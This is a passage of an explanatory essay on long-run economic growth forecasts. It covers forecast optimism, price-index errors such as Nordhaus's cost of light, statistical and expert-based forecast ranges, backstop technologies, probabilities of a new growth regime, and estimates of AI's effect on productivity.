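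Ho and Mauro compared this rule with 308 projections that IMF and World Bank staff had made for 70 low-income countries, some of them 20 years ahead. For a country that had grown at the sample's average of 2.4 per cent, staff typically forecast 3.1 per cent for the next ten years, while the rule gave 2.0. The difference was larger over 20 years. Staff were optimistic about both fast growers, which they expected to keep growing fast, and slow growers, which they expected to do better than average.

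Errors of this size matter for public debt. In Ho and Mauro's example, a government expects its debt to stay at 50 per cent of GDP for 20 years. If growth is half a percentage point a year lower than forecast and policies do not change, the debt ends above 90 per cent.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because Ho and Mauro compared the long projections with the rule, not with actual growth. The oldest projections dated from 2006, so it was too early to check them against outcomes. The rule can also be badly wrong. Income per person in low-income countries grew by 1.2 per cent a year in the 1990s, so the rule predicts 1.6 per cent for the 2000s, but actual growth was 3.1 per cent. Japan's income per person rose tenfold in four decades, or about 5.9 per cent a year, but after any decade at that pace the rule would have predicted a little over 3 per cent for the next.

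Ho and Mauro could compare IMF forecasts for 188 countries with outcomes up to five years ahead. Forecasts for the current year were 0.06 percentage points too high on average, and those for three to five years ahead were about 0.34 too high. Optimism therefore grows with the horizon, at least over the first few years. At five years, the rule had a median error of only −0.08.

### Why one record is too low and the other too high

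The two records cover different periods, but in both, forecasters gave too much weight to recent experience. Economists in 1945 had just lived through the Depression, and the boom that followed was the fastest in history. Western Europe's income per person grew by 3.8 per cent a year in those decades, twice the long-run rate of the leading countries. The forecasters whom Kose, Ohnsorge and Sugawara studied had lived through a long expansion, and most of the outcomes the three could check came after the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. That crisis affected nearly all of the 38 countries at once, so they provide fewer than 38 separate tests.

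Forecast errors also differ between countries. According to Zilibotti's figures, income per person in the rich countries grew by more than 4 per cent a year from 1950 to 1970 and by 2.3 per cent from 1970 to 2000, while growth in the rest of the world rose from 2.2 to 3.1 per cent. Extending both trends in 1970 would have given forecasts at least 1.7 percentage points too high for the rich countries and 0.9 too low for the others. The Paley Commission made similar errors with minerals. It overestimated US consumption but underestimated consumption in the non-communist world as a whole for 11 of the 15 materials it considered, because the world economy grew much faster than anyone had thought likely in 1951.

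A forecast's horizon matters mainly because growth varies over time. A ten-year forecast may fall entirely within a boom or a slump, while a forty-year forecast usually includes some of each. The longer horizon helps a forecaster only if the country's growth has a stable average to return to. The United States has had one for 150 years, but many poorer countries have not, and Ho and Mauro find that growth persists less from one decade to the next in low- and middle-income countries than in rich ones. So the growing optimism at longer horizons in their sample is compatible with Keynes's hundred-year forecast being too low for the United States.

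The forecaster's job probably matters too. Japan's government was more optimistic than Japan's economists, and the IMF's errors were about half a point larger for countries about to enter one of its lending programmes. Officials have reasons to hope their policies will work, while people who publish warnings have the opposite incentive.

In 2004, Fogel guessed that economists meeting in 2024 would look back at how pessimistic they had been. But professional forecasts of American productivity growth made that year were too high by about a percentage point. Fogel's numerical forecast, that income per person in the rich Western countries would not grow by more than 2 per cent a year, was closer.

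### New goods and the statistics

A GDP forecaster predicts a statistic that leaves out part of what new goods do for people. To measure growth, statisticians take the increase in spending and remove the part that comes from higher prices. If they overestimate the rise in prices, they underestimate growth by the same amount.

Price indexes are especially likely to miss falls in the prices of new goods. Suppose a new kind of telephone costs $1,000 at launch and $200 five years later, when statisticians add it to their index. The index will record any later fall below $200, but not the earlier fall of $800. Such delays were long in practice. Reason (1997), an American magazine, pointed out that the consumer price index did not include video recorders until 1987 and was not due to include mobile phones until 1998.

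The Boskin Commission, a panel of economists that advised the US Senate, estimated that the Consumer Price Index had overstated inflation by about 1.3 percentage points a year before 1996. Some of the causes were unrelated to new goods, and the government has since corrected several of them. According to GAO's *Consumer Price Index*, a report by the auditors who work for Congress, the commission's former members put the remaining error at 0.73 to 0.9 percentage points after seven corrections, and thought that most of it came from new products and better quality. These figures are for consumer prices, so they don't carry over exactly to GDP.

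*Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to measuring what output statistics leave out. When a product disappears from the shops, statisticians often assume that its price would have risen as fast as the prices of products still on sale. If a better product drove it out, this assumption misses the gain. Aghion and colleagues reasoned that if newcomers are better, surviving firms should steadily lose market share to them. From the share that surviving businesses lost, they estimated that official statistics had missed about half a percentage point of American growth a year between 1983 and 2013. Most of the missing growth was in hotels and restaurants, and little was in manufacturing.

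A trend forecast is hardly affected if official statistics understate growth by a steady amount. If past growth was really 2.5 per cent and the official figure was 2 per cent, a forecaster who extends the official figure will match later official figures as long as statisticians keep missing the same half point. The forecaster doesn't have to foresee any new products, so an accurate GDP forecast tells us less than it seems to about how well someone foresaw the way people would live. A growing understatement would make a correct forecast look too high, but Aghion and colleagues find that the missing growth did not increase much after 2005, so it can't explain why the forecasts of 2004 failed.

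### The price of light

The most thorough study of what price indexes miss is about lighting. In the 1990s William Nordhaus burned 20 pounds of wood and measured the light with a meter, then did the same with sesame oil in a Roman lamp. He chose light because people want the same thing from a fire as from a light bulb, so he could compare the two directly. He measured it in lumen-hours (a candle gives off about 13 lumens, and a modern bulb almost a hundred times as many) and worked out how long people had to work to pay for it.

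| Date | Hours of work for 1,000 lumen-hours |
|---|---|
| Stone Age | 58 |
| 1800 | 5.4 |
| 1900 | 0.22 |
| 1992 | 0.00012 |

HumanProgress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* reports Nordhaus's estimates that the cost of light in working time fell about 25-fold in the nineteenth century and about 1,800-fold in the next 92 years. BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* expresses the same estimates in terms of a 60-hour working week. Sixty hours spent gathering and chopping wood produced as much light as a modern bulb gives in 54 minutes. By 1900, 60 hours of work paid for ten days of continuous light from a carbon filament bulb, by 1920 for more than five months, and by the early 1990s for 52 years.

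Someone forecasting from known technologies in 1800 would have considered candles and whale oil, but not kerosene, which arrived around 1850. Nordhaus told WFDD, an American radio station, that a day's work at that time bought about five hours of light, compared with ten minutes in ancient Babylon. Even a forecaster who knew about the electric bulb would have had to anticipate a 26-fold improvement in its efficiency, from 2.6 lumens per watt for a filament bulb in 1883 to 68 for a compact fluorescent bulb in 1992. The rest of the fall since 1900 in the work needed to buy light came from factors such as cheaper electricity and higher wages.

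Price indexes recorded very little of this. Nordhaus estimated in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* that they had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 in the nearly two centuries since 1800, or 3.6 to 3.9 per cent a year.

Few other goods have improved as much as light, or in a way that a meter can measure. Light's effect on total growth also depends on how much people spend on it. If lighting takes 1 per cent of a household's budget, an error of 3.7 per cent a year in its price adds less than 0.04 of a point to measured inflation. Statisticians would have to make errors this large on about 14 per cent of all spending to miss the half point of growth a year that Aghion and colleagues estimate.

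## Ways to represent inventions that nobody can name

A forecaster in 1800 could not have named the electric bulb, but could have allowed for a light source cheaper than a candle. Economists make this kind of allowance in four main ways. They widen the range around a forecast by as much as growth has varied in the past, ask experts how wide the range should be, put a placeholder technology with a price into their model, or give a probability to growth moving to a new rate. Kahn and Wiener deliberately left such surprises out of their "surprise-free" projection.

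### Ranges from past variation

Trend extrapolation uses only the average of past growth, but the same record shows how much growth has varied. If 25-year average growth has varied by half a percentage point, the next 25-year average will probably differ from earlier ones by a similar amount. A forecaster can estimate this variation without naming any future inventions.

The simplest version assumes that growth varies around a fixed average:

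range = past average ± t × s × √(1/T + 1/h)

T is the number of years in the record, h is the number of years ahead, and s measures how much growth varies. The multiplier t is about 1 for a range meant to contain the outcome two times in three. The term 1/T is included because a short record gives only a rough estimate of the true average, and 1/h because good and bad years ahead won't cancel completely.

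s is hard to estimate because slow swings, such as the slowdown after 1973, don't cancel out as recessions do. *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions* (Müller and Watson, 2016) therefore measures only the slow swings. It describes American growth from 1947 to 2014 as an average plus twelve smooth waves. The slowest takes twice the length of the record to complete a cycle and the fastest takes about 11 years, so the calculation leaves out anything quicker, including most recessions.

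They also have to decide how long swings in growth last. If growth always drifts back to a fixed average, a forecast range should get narrower as the horizon lengthens, because the swings have time to cancel, but if every shift is permanent, the range should get wider. Less than seventy years of data is too little to tell which is true, so Müller and Watson try many degrees of persistence and weight each by how well it fits the record. For American output per person, this gives the following ranges, in per cent a year.

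| Years ahead | Range meant to hold two times in three | Range meant to hold nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 to 3.0 | 0.3 to 3.7 |
| 25 | 1.3 to 2.6 | 0.7 to 3.0 |
| 50 | 1.5 to 2.4 | 0.8 to 2.8 |
| 75 | 1.5 to 2.4 | 0.9 to 2.7 |

Müller and Watson also calculate more cautious ranges, wide enough to contain the outcome as often as claimed whatever the true degree of persistence. At 75 years, the cautious two-in-three range starts at 0.5 per cent a year instead of 1.5. Income would triple over that time at 1.5 per cent but rise by less than half at 0.5 per cent. So the lower end of a long forecast depends heavily on whether a slow decade is temporary or a lasting change, which we can't determine from the data.

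Müller and Watson give one example of the method going slightly wrong. A forecaster in 1946 could have used the figures from 1901 onwards to predict growth over the next 46 years. Average growth had been 1.86 per cent, but two world wars and the Depression made s very large, at 8.5, so the formula gives a range of 0.1 to 3.7 per cent. Growth from 1947 to 1992 was 2.1 per cent. The range included this figure, but it also included rates close to Hansen's stagnation and a boom faster than any the country had sustained. Had the forecaster known that growth was about to become much steadier, with an s of 2.6, the range would have been 1.3 to 2.4 per cent. Müller and Watson call the wide range implausible in hindsight, but add that it was arguably more plausible in 1946, when forecasters disagreed about whether the 1930s would return.

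Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested this method and several simpler ones on historical data. With 1918 as the first starting point, they used 48 years of figures to make 68 per cent ranges for average growth over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then checked whether the outcomes fell inside. They repeated the test from each later year until the data ran out in 2020. They did this for output per person in 17 countries, and for productivity, prices, money, population and share returns in a similar set.

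The table gives the share of outcomes that fell inside the ranges for the typical series, with the spread across the middle half of all series in brackets. A perfectly calibrated method would score 68 per cent.

| Years ahead | Each year independent of the last | Growth partly carries over from year to year | Müller and Watson, persistence unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% (39–66) | 70% (61–80) | 73% (66–80) |
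| 25 | 42% (27–63) | 66% (53–78) | 67% (55–77) |
| 50 | 27% (13–59) | 54% (28–80) | 58% (32–81) |

A forecaster who treats each year as independent is far too confident, because good and bad years come in runs. The other two methods work well at 10 years and fairly well at 25. At 50 years, Lunsford and West found no method they would call well calibrated. An earlier version of their study, from 2021, reported a better typical result, but only a minority of the individual series came within ten points of 68 per cent. So the method can be right on average across countries and still give a particular country a range that is much too narrow or too wide.

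The result at 50 years is uncertain because a century of forecasts contains only two 50-year periods that don't overlap, and the world wars and the Depression hit most of these countries at once. A model can also achieve high coverage just by giving wide ranges. In the typical series, the ranges from a model that treats every change in growth as permanent contained 95 per cent of the outcomes at ten years and all of them at fifty, but they were about 7 and 24 times as wide as the narrowest model's.

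The models that performed best in the test put growth in American output per person at 1.5 per cent a year from 2021 to 2045, with a 68 per cent range of 0.7 to 2.3, according to NBER's *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2022). The Social Security Administration, which runs the federal pension system, projected a similar 1.6 per cent, with low and high scenarios of 1.2 and 2.1, but attached no probability to those scenarios. If the models are right and their errors follow a bell curve, growth has only about a four in ten chance of falling between the two scenarios.

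The method's main weakness is that it can only include surprises of the kinds and sizes already in the record. Lunsford and West's data start in the 1870s, by which time most of the 17 countries were industrialising, and all of them are rich today. The ranges therefore allow for inventions as important as electricity, but not for anything that changes growth as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

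Britain illustrates the problem with the simple formula. Output per person there rose by about 0.2 per cent a year from 1300 to 1700. If s was 3, because harvests were unreliable, the two-in-three range for the 80 years from 1820 to 1900 would have been about −0.2 to 0.6 per cent a year. The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates put actual growth at about 1.2 per cent. Even with four centuries of data, the forecaster would have given a narrow range and missed by nearly three times its half-width.

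### Ranges from experts

Christensen (2015), in slides on long-run productivity, argued for surveying economists partly because experts can take into account things that have never happened, which statistical methods can't. The forces behind productivity growth change over time, so simulations based on past data may not be informative enough.

Climate economists need such forecasts more than most. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that the social cost of carbon, which is the cost of emitting a ton today, depends on how rich people will be in two or three centuries. The US government used to take five scenarios of the world economy, treat them as equally likely, and extend them to 2300 by letting growth fall in a straight line to zero. This in effect assumed that inventions would stop raising incomes by 2300. In 2017 a National Academies panel criticized the government for giving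 no reason for this, and recommended combining statistical models with formal interviews of experts.

Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, asked economists for low, middle and high estimates of growth in six groups of countries. The central estimate was that world output per person would grow by 2.1 per cent a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Income would rise 6.5-fold by 2100 at that rate, 2.4-fold at one standard deviation below it, and 17-fold at one standard deviation above it. The experts' range was wider than that of the standard scenarios used in climate research. The study also produced ranges using Müller and Watson's method, but Lunsford and West point out that it did not test either set of ranges against outcomes.

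*The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) describes how Resources for the Future, the institute behind the 1963 resource projections, interviewed ten growth economists for about two hours each in 2019 and 2020. The ten included Robert Gordon, Erik Brynjolfsson and Charles Jones, who disagree on much. Each economist gave five estimates of output per person in the rich countries, ranging from the 1st to the 99th percentile, for each of 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300.

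The interviewers first tested how well the experts judged their own uncertainty. Each expert gave a middle estimate and a 90 per cent range for eleven quantities that the interviewers knew and the expert didn't. Someone with good judgement should miss about one range in ten. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least as badly by chance, so a score near zero indicates poor calibration. One expert declined to take part. The other nine scored between 0.0003 and 0.71, with six above the usual cut-off of 0.05. This panel did unusually well, since about three-quarters of the 530 experts in 49 earlier studies of this kind fell below the cut-off. Rennert and colleagues then combined the forecasts twice, once with equal weights and once counting only the six who had passed.

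Most of the experts expected growth to be slower than in the past hundred years. They most often attributed their high estimates to rapid technological progress, and their low ones to climate change, world conflict, natural disasters and health crises. The combined forecast put a 98 per cent probability on growth between −0.6 and 4.4 per cent a year. Some experts gave very wide ranges because they deliberately included unprecedented events. As a group, though, the experts gave narrower ranges and lower middle estimates than a purely statistical model did.

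The statistical model comes from *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2022), which extended the method of slow swings to 113 countries at once. The model uses 118 years of data and produces 2,000 possible paths to 2300. Some of these paths are extraordinary. Growth of 5 per cent a year until 2300 would raise average income more than 800,000-fold, to over $10 billion a person.

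A path like that would dominate the average if it stayed in the calculation. In the final version of the projections, income in the middle path rises about 12-fold by 2300. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an 800,000-fold rise would add 800 to the average multiple. Rennert and colleagues therefore limited growth in each path to the fastest and slowest rates that any country had ever sustained over each length of time, or to roughly the limits of the expert forecast (−0.88 and 5.1 per cent a year), whichever was looser. This changed fewer than 1 per cent of the figures at each end. They also dropped one expert's answers because they included events that would end civilisation, which were outside the scope of the survey.

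*Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022) gives the final figures. In the middle case, world output per person grows by 0.88 per cent a year between 2020 and 2300, which raises income about 12-fold. The 90 per cent range is 0.17 to 2.7 per cent a year, which corresponds to rises of about 1.6-fold to 1,700-fold.

The caps were reasonable for pricing carbon in American regulation. The discount rate also rises with growth, so very rich futures count for less. But the case for the caps relies on no country having sustained growth above 3 per cent a year for a century. An economist in 1700 could have said the same about 1 per cent. Even the Netherlands, one of the great successes of the sixteenth century, grew by only about 0.6 per cent a year on Maddison's figures. A cap set by the same rule in 1700 would have allowed for nineteenth-century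 growth only if the experts of the time had foreseen it.

The test of the experts has a similar limit. It shows which experts judge their own uncertainty well about quantities that somebody can look up. They may not judge it as well for 2100, and nobody can check the forecasts for 2050 until then. Growth economists also do not necessarily forecast better than anyone else. In Morikawa's survey of Japanese economists, the specialists in growth and macroeconomics did slightly worse than their colleagues.

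### A placeholder with a price

Sometimes a forecaster knows what an invention will do without knowing what it will be. Charles Babbage reasoned this way about what would replace coal. William Nordhaus made the idea usable in *The Allocation of Energy Resources* (1973). He defined a backstop technology as one that can meet the demand for energy and runs on a practically unlimited resource. It may be expensive and may not yet exist in a usable form, but the modeller gives it a price.

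This sets a ceiling on the price of the scarce fuel, and the ceiling affects prices long before anyone reaches it. An oil owner can sell a barrel now and invest the profit, or wait. To make waiting worthwhile, the profit on a barrel has to rise at the rate of interest. On the day when the oil runs out and the backstop takes over, oil can cost no more than the backstop. Working backwards from that day gives the price now:

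price today = extraction cost + (backstop price − extraction cost) × e^(−rT)

where r is the interest rate and T the number of years until the switch. Suppose that oil costs $20 a barrel to extract, the backstop costs the equivalent of $100, the interest rate is 5 per cent and the switch is 50 years away. The formula gives a price today of about $27. If the backstop costs $200 and the date stays the same, the price today is about $35. A technology that nobody has built can therefore change what a barrel should cost now, although the effect becomes tiny if the switch is a century away.

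Nordhaus kept the placeholder, called the backstop, in DICE, his model of the climate and the economy, where it stands for whatever can replace the last of the fossil fuels. In the 2016 version it costs $550 for each ton of carbon dioxide avoided in 2015, and the price falls by 2.5 per cent every five years, to about $360 by 2100. It takes over when the price of carbon reaches that level, so its arrival date is a result of the model and depends on how much people want to cut emissions. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE. In that version, a faster-growing economy that has to limit warming to 2°C needs the backstop sooner.

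The placeholder's price also affects the cost of smaller emissions cuts. In the 2016 model, the cost of avoiding one more ton is the backstop price times the share of emissions already avoided, with that share raised to the power 1.6. When the economy has halved its emissions, the next ton costs about a third of the backstop price, or roughly $180 at the 2015 figure. A guess about an uninvented technology therefore affects decisions about measures that exist today.

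Nobody can test a placeholder as Lunsford and West tested their ranges, because there is only one of it and it hasn't arrived. But we can check whether the idea still works when the expected technology fails. In 1973 Nordhaus had nuclear power in mind, above all the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses. Breeders never became an important source of electricity, while solar power, which had looked much less promising, fell in cost by 85 per cent between 2010 and 2020, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. A model that relied on the breeder by name would have been wrong, but one with a placeholder needed only a new price. That price may still have been much too cautious, since DICE's backstop gets only about 5 per cent cheaper in a decade. Solar power and the backstop aren't fully comparable, though, because the backstop also has to cover the hardest uses, such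 as aircraft and cement.

Hansen could have used something like this in 1938. He knew that the next great industry had to absorb capital, and he had a rough idea of how much. He could have included an unnamed industry of that size with, say, an even chance of arriving within ten years.

The method works only for known tasks, however, and many inventions create new ones. A forecaster in 1930 would not have included a placeholder for searching the world's libraries from home, because nobody was paying for that. People's spending on the old way of doing a task also limits how much a placeholder can add. If energy takes 5 per cent of all spending and a new source halves its cost, people make a one-time saving of about 2.5 per cent of their spending. One placeholder can correct a forecast of energy use, but a forecast of total growth would need a steady supply of them, and assuming such a supply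 amounts to extrapolating a trend.

### A chance of a new growth regime

All the methods so far start from the growth of the last 150 years. The Industrial Revolution began a new growth regime, in which Britain's long-run growth in output per person rose from 0.2 per cent a year to more than 1 per cent and has not fallen back. The change was not obvious at the time. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimated that British output per person was still growing by only about half a per cent a year between 1801 and 1831, when steam engines and cotton mills were already famous.

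A few writers have tried to estimate when such a change might happen again. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, fitted growth curves to rough estimates of world output over two million years. He found three regimes, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Output grew a few hundred-fold in each, and roughly a hundred times faster than in the one before. Hanson thought this "weakly suggests" that a new regime might begin within a century, with output doubling in days. The evidence is weak because the pattern rests on only two transitions.

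David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, dropped the separate regimes. In his model, growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger, because a bigger economy can support more people looking for ideas, and random shocks make growth faster or slower than this trend. He fitted the model to world output since 10,000 BC. The fitted model implies that output will become infinite, with a median date of 2047. Roodman didn't take this literally. The result means that some part of the model must stop holding before then, but also that steady growth is not the only pattern consistent with the past.

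Most of the historical figures fall near the middle of the range that Roodman's fitted model predicts. But he fitted it to the whole series, including the Industrial Revolution, so a good fit doesn't show that the model could have predicted it. A fairer test is what a forecaster in 1700 would have predicted using the same approach.

A simple version is easy to work out. Assume that the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, so that when output doubles, growth doubles too. Output then follows the curve

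output = C / (D − year)

where D is the date at which output becomes infinite. Maddison put world output at about $248 billion in 1500 and $371 billion in 1700, in 1990 prices. These two figures give a D of about 2100. The table compares this accelerating curve with an ordinary trend of 0.2 per cent a year through the same two points, in billions of dollars.

| | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
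| Trend of 0.2 per cent | 470 | 520 | 570 |
| Accelerating growth | 530 | 640 | 790 |
| Maddison's estimate | 690 | 1,110 | 2,730 |

The accelerating curve does better than the trend, and a forecaster using it in 1700 would have expected growth to rise. But its figure for 1913 is still too low by a factor of 3.5, because the Industrial Revolution was much faster than a smooth acceleration from the earlier data. The date at which the curve reaches infinity also depends heavily on how fast growth is assumed to rise with output. If growth rises by only half when output doubles, the curve fitted to the same two figures reaches infinity in the 2450s.

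The same arithmetic fails in the opposite direction for later data. Fitted to Maddison's figures for 1913 and 1973, the curve reaches infinity in about 1985, but growth slowed instead. In a better-known 1960 paper in *Science*, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of world population. Their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population stayed close to the curve for a decade or so, then growth began to fall. In November 2026 there were about 8.3 billion people, and the population was growing by less than 1 per cent a year.

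These test the idea rather than Roodman's own model, which has random shocks and allows growth to respond less strongly to size. The early data are also poor, since nobody measured world output in 1500 and Maddison's figures for it are partly guesswork. Still, forecasts that assumed accelerating growth would have been much too low before the Industrial Revolution and much too high at the peak of the post-war boom.

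Tom Davidson (2021), also at Open Philanthropy, compared three readings of this history in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* Growth may have been accelerating all along, with a pause since about 1970. It may have stepped up once, around the Industrial Revolution, and then settled. Or we may understand the causes too poorly to say much about the next change. Davidson also built a variant of Roodman's model in which each doubling of output changes the growth rate by an amount drawn at random from past changes. This modest change to the model moved the median date of explosive growth back by about fifty years, towards the end of the century, which gives some support to the third reading.

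### A worked example

A forecaster who takes that reading can still allow for a new regime by giving it a yearly probability. Suppose output per person grows by 1.8 per cent a year, the rate to which growth falls by 2100 in DICE, according to Ye and colleagues. Each year there is a 0.5 per cent chance that growth moves to 5 per cent and stays there. The forecast covers 50 years, and all rates compound continuously.

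The chance that no switch happens in 50 years is e^(−0.005 × 50), or 78 per cent, so the chance of a switch is 22 per cent. Without a switch, output rises to e^(0.018 × 50), or 2.46 times its starting level. If the switch came on the first day, output would rise 12-fold. Later switches have less time to raise output, and the average over all possible switch dates is about 6.3 times the starting level.

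The median is the outcome that half of all futures exceed. Here 78 per cent of futures follow the 1.8 per cent path exactly, so the median is that path, as if the chance of a switch did not exist. The mean does change. If λ is the yearly chance, g the gain in the growth rate (0.032) and T the number of years,

mean output ÷ output without a switch = e^(−λT) + λ/(λ + g) × (e^(gT) − e^(−λT))

which comes to 0.78 + 0.56, or 1.34. Mean output is 34 per cent higher than it would be without the chance of a switch. That is equivalent to steady growth of 2.4 per cent a year. Two forecasters could agree on every assumption and still publish 1.8 and 2.4 per cent, because one reports the median and the other the mean.

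Both answers are valid. A finance ministry that wants its pension plan to work in most futures should look at the median and the outcomes below it. An economist calculating a policy's average benefit over all futures needs the mean, which includes the 22 per cent, but the mean depends heavily on the yearly chance.

| Yearly chance of a switch | Chance within 50 years | Median output | Mean output |
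|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | unchanged | 7% higher |
| 0.5% | 22% | unchanged | 34% higher |
| 1% | 39% | unchanged | 64% higher |
| 2% | 63% | 63% higher | 113% higher |

The median changes only if a switch to a new regime within 50 years is more likely than not, which requires a yearly chance of about 1.4 per cent. At lower yearly chances, a central path alone doesn't show whether the chance of a switch is negligible or substantial.

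The mean is even more sensitive to the new growth rate. With a yearly chance of 0.5 per cent, a switch to 3 per cent growth raises mean output by 9 per cent, while a switch to 10 per cent growth makes it 4.2 times as high. Rennert and colleagues had this problem with their extreme paths. The same yearly chance that growth stops for good lowers mean output by only about 8 per cent, because a stagnant economy can lose no more than the growth it would have had. A forecaster who gives equal chances to a boom and to stagnation will therefore still get a mean above the median.

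The 0.5 per cent yearly chance of a new regime could come from measuring the time between regimes by growth, as Hanson does. If a regime lasts until output has grown a few hundred-fold, it lasts about eight doublings. At 3 per cent growth a year, the world economy doubles every 23 years, so eight doublings take about 185 years, and the yearly chance is about 0.5 per cent. Counting the same two changes, farming and industry, by the calendar gives two in about 12,000 years, or 0.02 per cent a year, which would raise mean output by only about 1 per cent. The calendar count assumes that a farming society was as likely to start an industrial revolution in any given century as a society with laboratories, which is hard to believe. The count by doublings assumes that regimes end after a certain amount of growth, and two cases are very thin evidence for that.

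American growth since 1870 gives a partial check, because output per person has stayed near its 2 per cent trend for about 155 years without a switch. If the yearly chance of a switch had been 2 per cent, the probability of such a long run would have been less than 5 per cent, so the record is fairly strong evidence against a chance that high. The probability is 46 per cent if the yearly chance is 0.5 per cent and 86 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent, so the record is less than twice as likely under the lower chance. The effect on mean output is 7 per cent at the lower chance and 34 per cent at the higher one.

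## Forecasts of AI and growth, and what they assume about future AI

Forecasters now discuss artificial intelligence (AI) more than any other candidate for a new growth regime. Some expect it to add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to American growth over the next decade, while others expect the whole economy to grow by 30 per cent a year or more. Keynes could leave future inventions unnamed because his trend already allowed for them, but anyone forecasting the effect of AI has to decide whether to count only the AI of the past few years or also systems that nobody has built yet.

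### Counting the tasks that known AI can do

The lowest forecasts come from a calculation by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He treats the economy as a long list of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or answering a customer's email, and asks how much cheaper AI makes some of them. The answer is a version of a result known as Hulten's theorem:

gain in TFP = share of GDP spent on the tasks AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

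If a country spends 5 per cent of its income on a group of tasks and AI makes them 20 per cent cheaper, it can produce the same output with 1 per cent fewer resources. This rule works well for small changes but less well for large ones, because people shift their spending when prices change a lot.

Acemoglu estimated that tasks AI could take over or speed up account for about 20 per cent of GDP, and assumed that firms would find AI worth using for about 23 per cent of those, or 4.6 per cent of GDP. With an average cost saving of about 14 per cent on these tasks, TFP rises by 0.66 per cent over ten years, or 0.07 of a percentage point a year. He presents this as an upper limit.

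Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, applied the same formula for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. He put 40 per cent of GDP in tasks that AI could affect, twice Acemoglu's share. Both used ratings from a study by Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues, who sorted the tasks in each occupation by how much of the work AI could do. Most of the difference comes from one category, tasks of which AI could do 50 to 90 per cent, which the study gives a score of 0.5. Acemoglu read the score as half the work and left the category out, because he counted only tasks of which AI could do more than half. Arnon used the midpoint, 70 per cent, and included it.

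The OECD has published the highest of these estimates. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, multiplied exposure by an average gain of 30 per cent and by the share of firms they expected to use AI in their core business. They based the speed of adoption on earlier technologies. AI spreads like electricity in the slow case, like computers and the internet in the medium case, and like mobile phones in the fast case.

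| | Acemoglu | Arnon | Filippucci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks | 20% of GDP | 40% of GDP | 50–80% of tasks in finance and similar services, 10–30% in farming, mining and building |
| How widely firms use AI for them | 23% of exposed tasks | 23% at first, then more | 30% to about 60% of American firms by 2034 |
| Saving or gain per task | about 14% of all costs | 25% of labour costs, rising to 40% | 30% of all costs |
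| Added to US growth, points a year | 0.07 | 0.2 at the peak | 0.4–1.3 |

The OECD figure is for labour productivity, which also includes the effect of extra investment, so it is a little higher than a TFP figure would be. But most of the gap arises because Filippucci and colleagues count a 30 per cent time saving as a 30 per cent saving on everything the task uses, including computers and office space, and because they expect far more firms to use AI. For Italy and Japan, which have less finance and consulting, they estimate 0.2 to 0.8 points.

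These forecasts are based on known technologies, and the gains they project are one-time. In Arnon's projection, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to growth in 2025 and 0.2 in 2032. The effect then fades as firms run out of tasks to hand over to AI, leaving less than 0.04 percentage points a year, which persists because the industries that use AI most were already growing faster than the rest. Output is 1.5 per cent higher in 2035 and 3.7 per cent higher in 2075 than it would be without AI. Similarly, the Congressional Budget Office's 2026 outlook adds 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth for AI over the next decade, according to Third Way's *How will AI impact the federal budget*.

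The inputs to these forecasts reflect the AI of about 2023. The OECD figures are based on what large language models (programs such as ChatGPT, trained on huge amounts of text) could do that year, either alone or with extra software built around them. Arnon's cost savings are based partly on experiments in which people writing with ChatGPT-3.5 worked 40 per cent faster and customer-service staff using AI completed 14 per cent more tasks. Models have improved a great deal since. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and Carollo and colleagues cite it as an example of AI speeding up research. This suggests that the 2023 ratings are out of date, though it doesn't show that AI has made routine work such as processing insurance claims cheaper.

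Tom Cunningham, an economist who compiled forecasts of AI's effect on growth from 2025 to 2035, found in October 2025 that many economists' forecasts in effect assume no further progress in AI. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, quote his conclusion that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) give the same explanation in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*: most AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task a person can, while most economists do not.

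Arnon's forecast allows for progress in AI. His starting figures are just under 10 per cent of GDP and a 25 per cent saving. Multiplying these by labour's share of costs gives a gain of 1.4 per cent if that share is about 60 per cent. His later figures, 15 per cent of GDP and a 40 per cent saving, give 3.6 per cent, close to his published result for 2075. So more than half of the eventual gain comes from better AI, wider use and the growth of the industries that use it. But the gain takes fifty years, and the forecast still covers only the tasks that raters judged AI able to do in 2023.

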